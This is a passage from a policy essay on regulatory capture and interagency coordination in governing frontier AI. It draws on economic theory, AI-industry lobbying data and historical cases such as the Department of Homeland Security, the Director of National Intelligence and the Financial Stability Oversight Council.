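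The New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls this definition exceptionally demanding, and people rarely agree on what the public interest is. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that statutes could define it, so that capture would mean policy drifting from what the legislature intended. This test works poorly for frontier AI in the United States, where Congress has not passed a statute on how developers must contain their models. It would also miss lobbying that shaped the statute itself.

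Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, where industry influence makes regulation worse but the public still gains from having it, from strong capture, where the public would be better off without the regulation. They suspect that most regulation is weakly captured and that strong capture is much less common. If they are right, evidence of industry influence over an AI agency would usually be a reason to repair the agency rather than abolish it.

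### One target or several

*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) is the best-known formal argument for dividing regulators. It assumes that regulators may be corrupt and shows that splitting tasks and information between them can reduce the damage.

Suppose an AI law lets inspectors block a model for either of two faults, a dangerous hacking ability or an insecure test environment. One reported fault costs the developer $8 million, mostly through delay. Two cost $10 million, because the first already blocks the model and the second adds only some repair work. A corrupt inspector offers to hide a fault in exchange for cash or a future job.

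An inspector who checks for both faults and finds both can ask the developer for a bribe of almost $10 million to hide them. With two inspectors, each checks for one fault and can't see the other's findings. When the first finds a dangerous hacking ability, hiding it saves the developer $8 million if the test environment is sound, but only $2 million if the environment leaks and the second inspector reports it. The first inspector doesn't know which is true, so $2 million is the most the developer is certain to agree to pay.

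| Faults in the model | Highest price for a single inspector | Highest safe price for two inspectors together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | $8 million | $2 million |
| Both | $10 million | $4 million |

To keep inspectors honest, the government has to make honesty worth at least as much to them as a bribe, through better pay, rewards or the threat of punishment, and dividing the work makes this cheaper.

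The numbers hold only if inspectors ask for prices they know the developer will accept. This is plausible if a rejected offer could expose them, but a bolder inspector might risk asking for $8 million. Laffont and Martimort's result depends on the same condition. The inspectors must also not share their findings with each other, because if they pooled everything and negotiated together, they could charge as much as a single inspector.

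American competition law may be a real example. In 1914 Congress created the Federal Trade Commission, although the Justice Department already enforced the law against monopolies. The official reason was that the department had too much work. Aubert and Laffont (2000), in *Multiregulation in developing countries*, point out that a specialised bureau inside the department would have solved that problem. They think Congress may also have wanted the two agencies to compete, to limit each one's discretion.

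Dividing authority among several regulators makes capture harder if each can block a developer, but easier if the developer can choose which one to deal with. Suppose each regulator has a 20% chance of being too friendly to the developer, independent of the others. With a single regulator, the risk is 20%. With three regulators whose approval is all required, the chance that all are too friendly is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If the developer needs only one approval and can pick the regulator, the chance that it finds a friendly one is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

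American mortgage lenders could once choose between regulators. In 2007 Countrywide, one of the largest, changed its legal form so that the Office of Thrift Supervision would oversee it. The Office was funded by fees from the firms it supervised, and one of them, Washington Mutual, supplied more than a tenth of its revenue before failing in 2008. Congress later abolished the Office.

Each of Britain's regulators covers a different part of a product, so a company that won over one would escape scrutiny on that part, whatever the others did. Developers could also win over small, thinly staffed regulators one at a time, which is the best argument for a single agency with its own testers.

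A strong federal regulator backed by independent state enforcement would give the United States some of the benefits of both a single regulator and several. The three newest bills in Congress would allow this, but H.R. 9925's limits on state laws would remove much of the protection against a federal office that became too friendly to industry. The risks of federal and state capture would still not be fully independent, because the same companies lobby in Washington and in the states.

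Groups other than AI developers might also want to sway a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a centralised agency would attract lawyers, media companies, healthcare firms and others whose business AI threatens. These groups might want rules that slow AI down to protect their incomes. They could also lobby separate regulators, and might have more success there, because the regulator of a profession often knows that profession much better than it knows AI.

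### What AI companies have done so far

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 interviews held in early 2024 with AI policy experts, none of whom then worked for a company that developed general-purpose models. In 15 of the interviews, experts named agenda-setting as an important way for companies to influence policy, for instance by arguing that regulation would help China. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence through academia in 10, and control over information in nine. One expert said that companies like to argue over technical details because they know far more about them than officials do.

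Most of the experts did not think the industry had captured American AI policy. When they worried about capture, they mostly expected it to lead to weak rules or none. The interviews took place before any of the 2026 bills, and the sample was small and not random, so the interviews are better evidence of how companies try to influence policy than of how often those attempts succeed.

A European case shows how hard the last step is to prove. Cédric O, a former French digital minister known as a critic of the technology industry, helped found the AI company Mistral. He then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted Mistral from some duties. His lobbying is clear evidence of intent and action, but the case doesn't pass Carpenter and Moss's test, because the final Act still covers general-purpose models and people disagree about whether lighter duties for a small European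 developer would harm the public.

The companies have since spent much more on politics. OpenAI's federal lobbying spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each spent roughly $3 million. In August 2025, backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports stronger rules. This open disagreement makes it harder to treat developers as one lobby, although they could still agree on narrower matters, such as limits on what they must disclose. The campaign money is also spent on electing legislators, who could weaken one regulator or many in a single vote.

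People have also moved in both directions between government and AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American safety institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Rishi Sunak, who founded the British institute as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft the same year. Jade Leung worked at OpenAI before joining the British institute. These moves show that both sides recruit from a small pool of people, but they aren't evidence that anyone did a company a favour, and a few prominent examples can't show how common such moves are.

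Public comments on AI policy give less cause for alarm. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than others did, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. This is the opposite of what we would expect if businesses were overwhelming officials with technical evidence. However, the study covers only public comments. A company's most valuable information is usually unpublished, and the company can share it in a private meeting without citing anything.

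Birhane, Angius and colleagues are more alarmed in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* reports that they searched news coverage of major AI events and identified 27 established patterns of corporate capture. It likens the methods to those of tobacco, drug and oil companies. News coverage is useful for finding tactics but doesn't measure their effect well, because journalists are more likely to report a company's pressure on a minister than the minister's quiet refusal.

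### Agencies that both promote and police an industry

A legislature can bias a regulator towards industry by also telling it to help the industry grow. Companies can then argue, without corrupting anyone, that a strict rule would defeat part of the agency's own mission. The US Atomic Energy Commission had this problem until Congress split it up.

The Minerals Management Service is a more recent example. It leased the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them and regulated their drilling safety. In 2010 BP's Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers. The Interior Department then split the Service's work among three bodies, one each for leasing, safety and revenue. Many commentators said the disaster was clearly a case of capture. Carpenter and Moss consider that plausible but want better proof. In the same book, Christopher Carrigan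 argues that the Service was largely responding to politicians and the public, who wanted more domestic oil. If so, a new director or a tighter ethics code would not have been enough, because the agency's instructions were part of the problem.

Legislators still give regulators growth objectives, as Parliament did in 2023 when it told Britain's two main financial regulators to support growth and international competitiveness as a secondary aim. Davies and Smakman studied such objectives in finance and medicines, and concluded that they can compromise safety without bringing much public benefit. This is a judgement based on case studies and interviews, which don't measure how much a growth objective reduces safety. A regulator can also fail by ignoring a technology's benefits, as critics accuse the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of doing. But a regulator can consider those benefits when it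 writes a rule without having a duty to make the industry bigger.

Several AI bodies belong to departments that promote industry. The American Center is in the Commerce Department, and Japan's safety institute is part of an agency under the economy and industry ministry. When the EU's AI Office opened in 2024, it had a unit for AI safety and others for encouraging innovation. These arrangements matter more for a body that can block models than for one that only tests them. Moving the American Center out of Commerce would therefore become more urgent if Congress gave it binding powers.

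### Rules that shut out smaller firms

Opponents of AI regulation also warn of capture, but they usually fear rules that are too strict. Big companies can afford lawyers, audits and licences that small ones may not be able to. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that hasty lawmaking may expose the public to capture, particularly in a fast-moving industry where a few companies hold most of the resources and expertise. The charter of the White House's Super Intelligence Force also names regulatory capture as a danger.

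There is reason to fear industry capture. One former congressional aide told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want their existing practices made into law, which would cost them little and force competitors to catch up. But experts mentioned companies using AI policy against competitors in only three of the 17 interviews, and one thought barriers to entry hardly mattered when training a model could cost a billion dollars. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, which opposes a central regulator, concedes that technology companies have seldom lobbied for such barriers in recent decades.

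The risk of capture depends largely on whom the rules cover. A licence for every AI developer would burden small firms heavily. The revenue threshold in H.R. 9925 would let a start-up grow very large before it had to meet the main duties. The threshold makes it harder for the biggest companies to use the law against smaller competitors, though they might still lobby to extend the law to those competitors.

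### Remedies and the evidence for them

Fixed terms help when an industry pressures a regulator through politicians, because a minister can't easily dismiss the regulator for offending a donor. They do little to stop officials from favoring companies that might later hire them, and may make that problem worse, since an official whose term is ending needs a new job. Fixed terms may also fail to protect officials, as the nuclear commissioner's dismissal showed.

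A levy on developers would protect a regulator's budget from legislators who wanted to cut it. But relying on fees from the firms it regulates is risky if they can switch to another regulator, as they could with the Office of Thrift Supervision. The UK avoids part of that problem because financial firms fund the Financial Conduct Authority and can't replace it with another regulator. An AI levy would still come from very few companies. If five developers paid equal shares and one left the market, the regulator would lose a fifth of its budget, so it would need a reserve.

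Cooling-off rules make officials wait before taking certain jobs or lobbying former colleagues. US law bars many senior officials from lobbying their old agency for a year, but they can usually start advising a company behind the scenes immediately. A complete ban on industry jobs would be stronger, but it would put off specialists the regulator badly needs. De Chiara and Schwarz's model supports a conditional restriction, which would deter officials from favouring a future employer while leaving good careers open to those who did not. Somebody would have to judge which officials had been too friendly to industry, which would be difficult in an agency that made only a few large decisions a year.

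Regulators that test AI models themselves depend less on companies for information. Davies and Smakman recommend that regulators and independent bodies, not the companies, lead in deciding how to measure safety. AISI's December tests show that a government team can do this for hacking. Such a team still needs a legal right to access the models that matter.

Public records of meetings, comments and job moves make capture easier to detect. Campaigners used the EU's register to calculate that 77% of senior Commission officials' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency alone would curb industry influence. Public records would still help researchers apply Carpenter and Moss's test, particularly if the regulator also published each draft of a rule and the reasons for changing it.

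Outside reviewers can challenge a regulator that sides with industry. *The Politics of Government Decision Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) describes public hearings as one way to do this, because advocacy groups can try to change a proposed rule there. The groups need money and expertise to do so, and AI companies have far more of both.

The best evidence on outside reviewers comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors. In an experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues published in 2013, some factories instead got an auditor at random. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The auditors that factories chose themselves often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. The randomly assigned auditors reported much more accurately, and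 their factories cut pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most.

H.R. 9925 would have AI developers hire the private verifiers who judge them, which is close to Gujarat's old system. Congress could instead have the regulator assign a verifier to each developer and pay the verifier from a levy. The assignments could not be very random with only a few developers and verifiers, but a verifier would no longer lose a client by reporting bad news.

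## Whether coordination without authority can settle turf conflicts

Splitting authority among several agencies can protect against capture, but it can also cause turf conflicts, which are disputes between agencies or legislative committees over who gets the authority, the budget or the credit. Supporters of coordination think a council or task force can settle these disputes while every agency keeps its powers. Sceptics think someone needs the power to impose a decision on the agencies that lose.

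### Why agencies fight over some tasks and avoid others

The economist William Niskanen argued in 1971 that officials try to enlarge their budgets because a bigger budget brings staff, promotions and prestige. If he was right, many agencies should try to claim an AI risk that no one owns as soon as money comes with it.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson reached a different view in *Bureaucracy* (1989), the classic account of how American agencies behave. He thought officials often care more about autonomy than size. They want a task that they know how to do and that no rival claims, and they may turn down money for one that doesn't fit. The policy consultant davekasten collected several of Wilson's examples in a review on LessWrong:

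- The FBI did not want funds for narcotics investigations, because agents could solve a kidnapping but could never "solve" drug trafficking.
- The Agriculture Department tried to give away the food stamp programme, which made up two-thirds of its budget.
- The military services accepted smaller budgets in return for less oversight by the Pentagon.
- Staff at the Social Security Administration liked sending out pensions on time, but hated having to judge who was too disabled to work. Morale collapsed and the agency missed its deadlines.

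In *Getting Down to Details*, his review of the book for Reason, Niskanen complained that Wilson offered almost as many explanations as facts. The complaint has some merit, since almost any refusal can be attributed to culture afterwards. But the examples show that agencies sometimes refuse even when promised a bigger budget.

Loss of control over AI has most of the features that make officials avoid responsibility for a problem. The agency responsible would have to prevent accidents at companies it mostly could not give orders to. Nobody would notice its successes, and after a failure its head would be the obvious person to blame. Testing frontier models is much more attractive because it brings early access to the technology and attention from the White House. Agencies may therefore compete to test models while none volunteers to make developers contain them.

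Avoidance is also easier when many agencies could act. The legal scholar William Buzbee calls this the "regulatory commons" problem and argues that it gives each potential regulator an incentive to ignore even a widely recognised harm. An agency that does nothing avoids the burden of acting and shares the blame with all the others.

Canada's financial regulators show both rivalry and avoidance, if *On AI, Canadian regulators are built to lag*, a critical article in Investment Executive, is right. Canada has 13 provincial and territorial securities regulators, and a plan for them to cooperate more closely collapsed because provinces would not compromise. When AI reached retail finance, regulators issued a notice that reminded firms existing securities law still applied but included little about how AI might affect customers. The article proposes that two of the regulators lead a group with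 12 months to assign responsibility for AI uses that cross regulatory boundaries.

A voluntary group is better suited to settling disputes over tasks that several agencies want than to getting agencies to take on tasks they don't want. Agencies that want the same task have a reason to attend and bargain, but an agency that doesn't want a task can attend meetings for years without accepting it, unless somebody has the power to assign it.

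### A merger: the Department of Homeland Security

After the attacks of September 2001, Congress put 22 agencies and offices, with about 180,000 staff, into a Department of Homeland Security, which opened in early 2003. Its secretary could give orders to the Coast Guard, the customs service and FEMA, and so could settle disputes among them. The FBI and CIA, which did much of the work of finding terrorists, stayed outside the department.

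GAO added the merger to its list of high-risk government programmes in 2003. In 2007 it checked the department against 171 expectations, from sources such as laws and the department's own plans, and found that the department had generally met 78. The department had made more progress on its missions than on management tasks such as hiring and purchasing, but GAO rated its progress on emergency preparedness as limited. More than 20 years after the merger, some of the department's financial and computer systems were still on GAO's high-risk list.

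FEMA lost its independence and some of its preparedness work in the merger. After FEMA responded poorly to Hurricane Katrina in 2005, Congress returned much of that work and restricted the secretary's power to take it away again. Inexperienced leaders and the size of the storm also contributed to the failure, so it is unclear how much the merger was to blame.

GAO checked whether the department did what lawmakers and its own plans required, but those checks could not show whether the country was safer than it would have been with 22 separate agencies.

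### A coordinator: the Director of National Intelligence

In 2004 Congress created a director to lead the intelligence agencies but left most of them inside other departments, above all the Defense Department. The director draws up the national intelligence budget, but needs the department head's agreement to move money out of a department or agency if the year's total would reach $150 million or 5% of its national intelligence funding. The law also protects the existing responsibilities of department heads.

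The limits of coordination without authority became obvious in 2009, when Dennis Blair, the director of national intelligence, claimed the right to choose the senior American intelligence representative in each foreign country. The CIA's station chief normally held that role, and the CIA's director, Leon Panetta, told his staff to disregard the instruction. The White House sided with Panetta, and Blair left the following year.

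The office's inspector general warned in 2008 that many intelligence employees, including senior officials, could not clearly explain what the office was for. Agencies that protected their turf faced few if any consequences.

The Senate intelligence committee then investigated why the agencies had failed to stop a man who tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit on Christmas Day 2009. It found that no agency saw itself as responsible for tracking and identifying all terrorist threats. Congress had created a counterterrorism centre under the director largely to bring that work together. So even five years after the government appointed a coordinator for a risk, there could still be no agency that took responsibility for it.

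The director has had more success with quieter reforms. For example, officials now generally have to work in another agency before they can reach senior ranks, which gives them contacts and some sympathy for how others work. Nobody has measured how much this improved intelligence, and most of the evidence is secret.

### A council: the Financial Stability Oversight Council

Before the 2008 financial crisis, no American regulator was responsible for the stability of the whole financial system. In 2010 Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which brings the main financial regulators together under the treasury secretary. For most problems, the council can only recommend that a regulator act. The regulator must either follow the recommendation or explain in writing why not.

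The council has one much stronger power, which is to place a large financial company that isn't a bank under the supervision of the Federal Reserve, the central bank. Using it takes a two-thirds vote that includes the treasury secretary. The council can therefore make an agency responsible for overseeing a dangerous company when none was before.

It used the power on four companies, and all four later escaped:

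| Company | Designated | Released | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GE Capital | 2013 | 2016 | It had sold more than half its assets |
| AIG | 2013 | 2017 | The council decided that it had become less of a threat |
| Prudential | 2013 | 2018 | The council decided that its failure would not threaten stability |
| MetLife | 2014 | 2016 | A court overturned the decision |

GE Capital's release was arguably a success, because the company became smaller and simpler while under supervision. The council lost the MetLife case because the judge found that it had departed from its own guidance and ignored the cost to the company, and the Trump administration later dropped the government's appeal. In 2019, with a new treasury secretary as chair, the council made designations harder. In 2023, under President Biden, it removed those obstacles. A council's legal powers can therefore stay the same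 while a change of chair largely determines whether it uses them.

The power to recommend also had some effect. In August 2012 the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission could not get enough votes to reform money market funds, which had suffered a run in 2008. The council publicly proposed reforms that November, and the commission adopted its own version in 2014. The pressure may well have helped, though the commission also had new members by then.

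GAO concluded in 2016 that the council's powers did not match its mission, because the council could not make regulators act on most of the risks it found. GAO suggested that Congress consider changing the law.

An AI council could have a similar power to place a developer under a particular regulator. But the Federal Reserve already knew how to supervise large financial firms and had the legal powers to do it. Congress would have to give some agency equivalent powers over AI developers before the council could assign developers to it.

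### GAO's eight practices

GAO has long advised agencies on how to cooperate better. Its current guidance, *Government Performance Management* (2023), sets out eight practices, each with questions to ask. The table gives one or two questions for each practice.

| Practice | Questions |
| --- | --- |
| Define common outcomes | Have the agencies agreed what they want to achieve, now and later? |
| Ensure accountability | How will they measure and report progress? |
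| Bridge organisational cultures | Do they trust each other and use the same terms? |
| Identify and sustain leadership | Who leads, and how will that last? |
| Clarify roles and responsibilities | Who does what, and how do they make decisions? |
| Include relevant participants | Is everyone who matters taking part, with the right skills? |
| Leverage resources and information | Where will the staff, money and data come from? |
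| Develop and update written agreements | Have they written the arrangement down, and do they revise it? |

The list is sensible, but GAO based it on experience rather than a test. It reviewed academic research, interviewed nine specialists and six award-winning senior officials, and analysed 58 of its own earlier reports for examples. In one example, several agencies were working on alternatives to the radioactive materials used in medicine and industry, so that terrorists would have fewer to steal, but the agencies had no common strategy.

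An earlier report, GAO's *Managing for Results*, looked at four interagency groups, including one on homelessness. GAO chose groups that already followed its practices and asked them what had worked. This is useful for finding ideas, but GAO didn't compare them with groups that ignored the practices.

Evidence on collaboration more generally is mixed. In 2012 Hayes and colleagues reviewed 16 studies of health services and local government working together, and found no reliable evidence that this improved health compared with ordinary services. In a 2015 study of 357 American watersheds, Tyler Scott found that water quality and habitats were better where collaborative groups existed, after adjusting for other differences. Neither study tested GAO's list, and agencies dealing with frontier AI would also be working against developers' commercial interests.

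Naming a lead agency is also not enough if it leads badly. According to the IBM Center for The Business of Government (2025), GAO said poor leadership by the US health department hindered the response to Covid-19 and the 2022 mpox outbreak. GAO asked Congress to require interagency groups to write collaboration plans based on GAO's practices. A plan would at least make it easier to see which agency had failed to do its part.

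### What reorganising costs

A government that gives up on coordination can move the work into one body. The Institute for Government's *Creating and dismantling government departments* estimates that a new British department costs at least £15 million to set up, plus up to £34 million in lost productivity. The second figure assumes that a fifth of staff lose a fifth of their productivity for ten months, according to Johnstone (2019) in *IfG reveals £15m cost of setting up new departments*. That loss equals about 3.3% of a year's staff costs (0.2 × 0.2 × 10/12).

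Mergers can cost much more if the merging departments paid staff different salaries for similar jobs. The Department for Work and Pensions cost an estimated £173 million to create in 2001, of which £140 million went on aligning pay. Officials had tested the arrangement around the country and planned it in detail, and the department has survived. By contrast, Gordon Brown created a department for universities and skills in 2007 partly to find a cabinet post for an ally, and abolished it two years later.

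For AI, the delay would matter more than the money. White and Dunleavy, in *Making and breaking Whitehall departments*, say prime ministers should expect to wait at least two years for concrete benefits. Britain's merger of its foreign and aid ministries took longer (Dunton, 2025), and computer problems hampered the response to the fall of Kabul and the invasion of Ukraine. Turnover in one senior grade almost doubled, from 5.3% to 10.4%.

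New regulators are not much quicker. Parliament passed the first law creating Ofcom in March 2002, but Ofcom did not take over its powers until December 2003, 21 months later. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened in July 2011, exactly a year after Congress created it. It went almost six more months without a permanent director, and its main mortgage rules took effect in January 2014.

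AI models improved a great deal in less time than any of this took. Only about eight months passed between AISI's 2026 reports of models beating its weakly defended test network and its hardest one. If a regulator took as long to open as Ofcom did, more than twice that time would pass before it had any powers.

This strengthens the case for widening an existing institute's mandate and then leaving it alone. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Dunlop points out that the British science department had only just got through the disruption of its creation when Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, broke it up in July.

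### The dispute over a Senate select committee

Legislators fight over turf too. A congressional committee with jurisdiction over AI can hold hearings, rewrite bills and question officials, and its members get attention. An agency may have to answer to several committees that want different things. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission counted at least 88 committees and subcommittees with some authority over homeland security, and urged Congress to consolidate them. The Senate created a homeland security committee, but other committees kept responsibility for immigration, the Coast Guard and airport security.

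Turf conflicts also affect AI legislation. In 2024 four senators spent almost a year developing AI proposals, then passed them to the existing committees, and no comprehensive law followed. In *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (27 November 2026), Faisal relayed a New York Times report that disputes over jurisdiction were slowing AI bills again. Legislators also disagree about policy, such as whether a federal law should override state laws, so turf conflicts don't fully explain the delay.

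Several Democrats want to bypass the existing committees by creating a new one. Senator Gallego has asked for a committee with bipartisan membership and leadership, subpoena power and a duty to recommend legislation (Office of Senator Gallego, *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*). Senator Ben Ray Luján called for a panel to coordinate AI policy in late September, according to *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026). IAPP notes that House Democrats have reportedly been preparing their own select committee.

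The question became part of a leadership contest after Democrats won the Senate in November. On 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper wrote to the two contenders for majority leader, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, proposing a select committee with the "power and resources" to keep up with AI (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He said it could "complement" existing committees. The next day, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (Associated Press, 2026) described Senate Democrats as still debating how best to act.

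The word "complement" will reassure committee chairs, but it doesn't settle how much authority Gallego's committee would have. The committee would recommend laws, but existing committees could ignore its recommendations unless the Senate also let it send bills to the floor. Otherwise, it would be another coordinating body without authority, although it could use subpoenas to get information that other committees lacked.

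Congress has let some select committees write bills, including the Senate intelligence committee, created in 1976. In June 2002 the House set up a nine-member select committee to combine other committees' suggestions into one homeland security bill. The select committee decided the final text that went to the full House, which passed the bill about five weeks after the committee was created. A similar committee for AI could be temporary and limited to one bill, which would threaten the chairs of existing committees less than a permanent committee would.

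Baird would instead start with a commission of legislators, former officials, AI developers and outside experts that would issue its first report within six months. The leaders of the relevant committees would sit on it, so they would have some stake in its advice. But the committees would still have to agree on a law.

### Overlap as insurance

The political scientist Martin Landau thought governments worried too much about duplication. In a 1969 article, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*, he argued that a reliable system can be built from unreliable parts if one part can take over when another fails, so reformers who remove every overlap may also remove the backup.

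If one agency misses 10% of dangerous faults in AI developers' test environments, adding a second, equally good agency whose mistakes are independent would reduce the share of faults missed to 1% (0.1 × 0.1). That is a large gain, even if the agencies sometimes quarrel over who should inspect first.

The gain disappears if each agency relies on the other. If both relax and each misses 40% of faults, together they miss 16%, which is worse than the 10% that one careful agency misses. Two agencies are better than one only if each misses less than about 32%, the square root of 10%. Gersen reports that Michael Ting's formal model leads to a similar conclusion about agencies that leave the effort to each other.

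Two agencies may also make the same mistake. If both have to trust a developer's account of its test environment, a false account can mislead both. Separate inspections would protect against this better than having both agencies read the same document.

Overlapping jurisdiction provided a backup after the attack on Hugging Face, because California's attorney general could sue under general law without waiting for a federal agency.

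### What successful coordinating bodies had

No study has compared enough coordinating bodies to isolate what makes them work, and some had easier problems than others. One of the clearest successes was President Clinton's council on the year 2000 computer problem, which existed because many old programs stored only the last two digits of a year. John Koskinen led the council from early 1998 with a small staff and no power to repair a department's computers. The president backed him, Congress supplied more than $3 billion in emergency money, and a House subcommittee published grades for each department.

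Federal computers had few serious failures on 1 January 2000. GAO credited strong leadership and cooperation, although no one can know how bad things would have been with less preparation. The council also had a fixed deadline, which agencies dealing with AI risks do not have.

Koskinen's council and the three bodies below differed in a few important ways:

| Body | Did its members have the powers they needed? | Who could settle a dispute? | Could outsiders follow progress? |
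| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Year 2000 council | Yes, over their own computers | The president, who backed the chair | Yes, through regular reports and grades |
| Financial Stability Oversight Council | For many risks, but not all | The council by vote on designations, but members decided most other matters | Partly, through annual reports |
| Director of National Intelligence | Mostly | The president, who did not always back the director | Seldom |
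| Britain's Brexit department | Mostly | The prime minister | Partly |

The most important difference for AI is whether a council's members already have the powers they need. The year 2000 council could concentrate on getting departments to fix systems they controlled, and the American car regulators could write joint standards because each already regulated cars. In the United States today, a council on loss of control of AI would have no member with the powers it needed.

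Someone also needs the authority to settle disputes between departments. The British government created a department in 2016 to manage the country's exit from the European Union, and other departments resented taking instructions from it. According to Dunton, Tim Durrant of the Institute for Government concludes that anything affecting the whole of government should be run from the centre. Civil Service World's *What does a century of MoG changes tell us about Burnham’s approach* reaches the same conclusion, on the grounds that an ordinary department cannot direct its equals.

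Moving responsibility for AI to the centre of government does not guarantee good coordination. Dunlop notes that the British AI minister now has responsibilities in two departments, and that government digital services moved to a third department. Earlier, when the Government Digital Service was in the Cabinet Office, it struggled to change other departments. A prime minister can settle any dispute but has time for only a few, so a lead official with their own staff is still needed for routine work.

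Public measures of progress matter most when agencies would rather avoid a task. In 1999, for example, a department that received a failing grade for its computers had to explain itself to Congress.

Leadership also has to last long enough for agencies to take it seriously. The Super Intelligence Force, for example, is due to finish in February 2027, so an agency that wants to avoid a task could wait until then.
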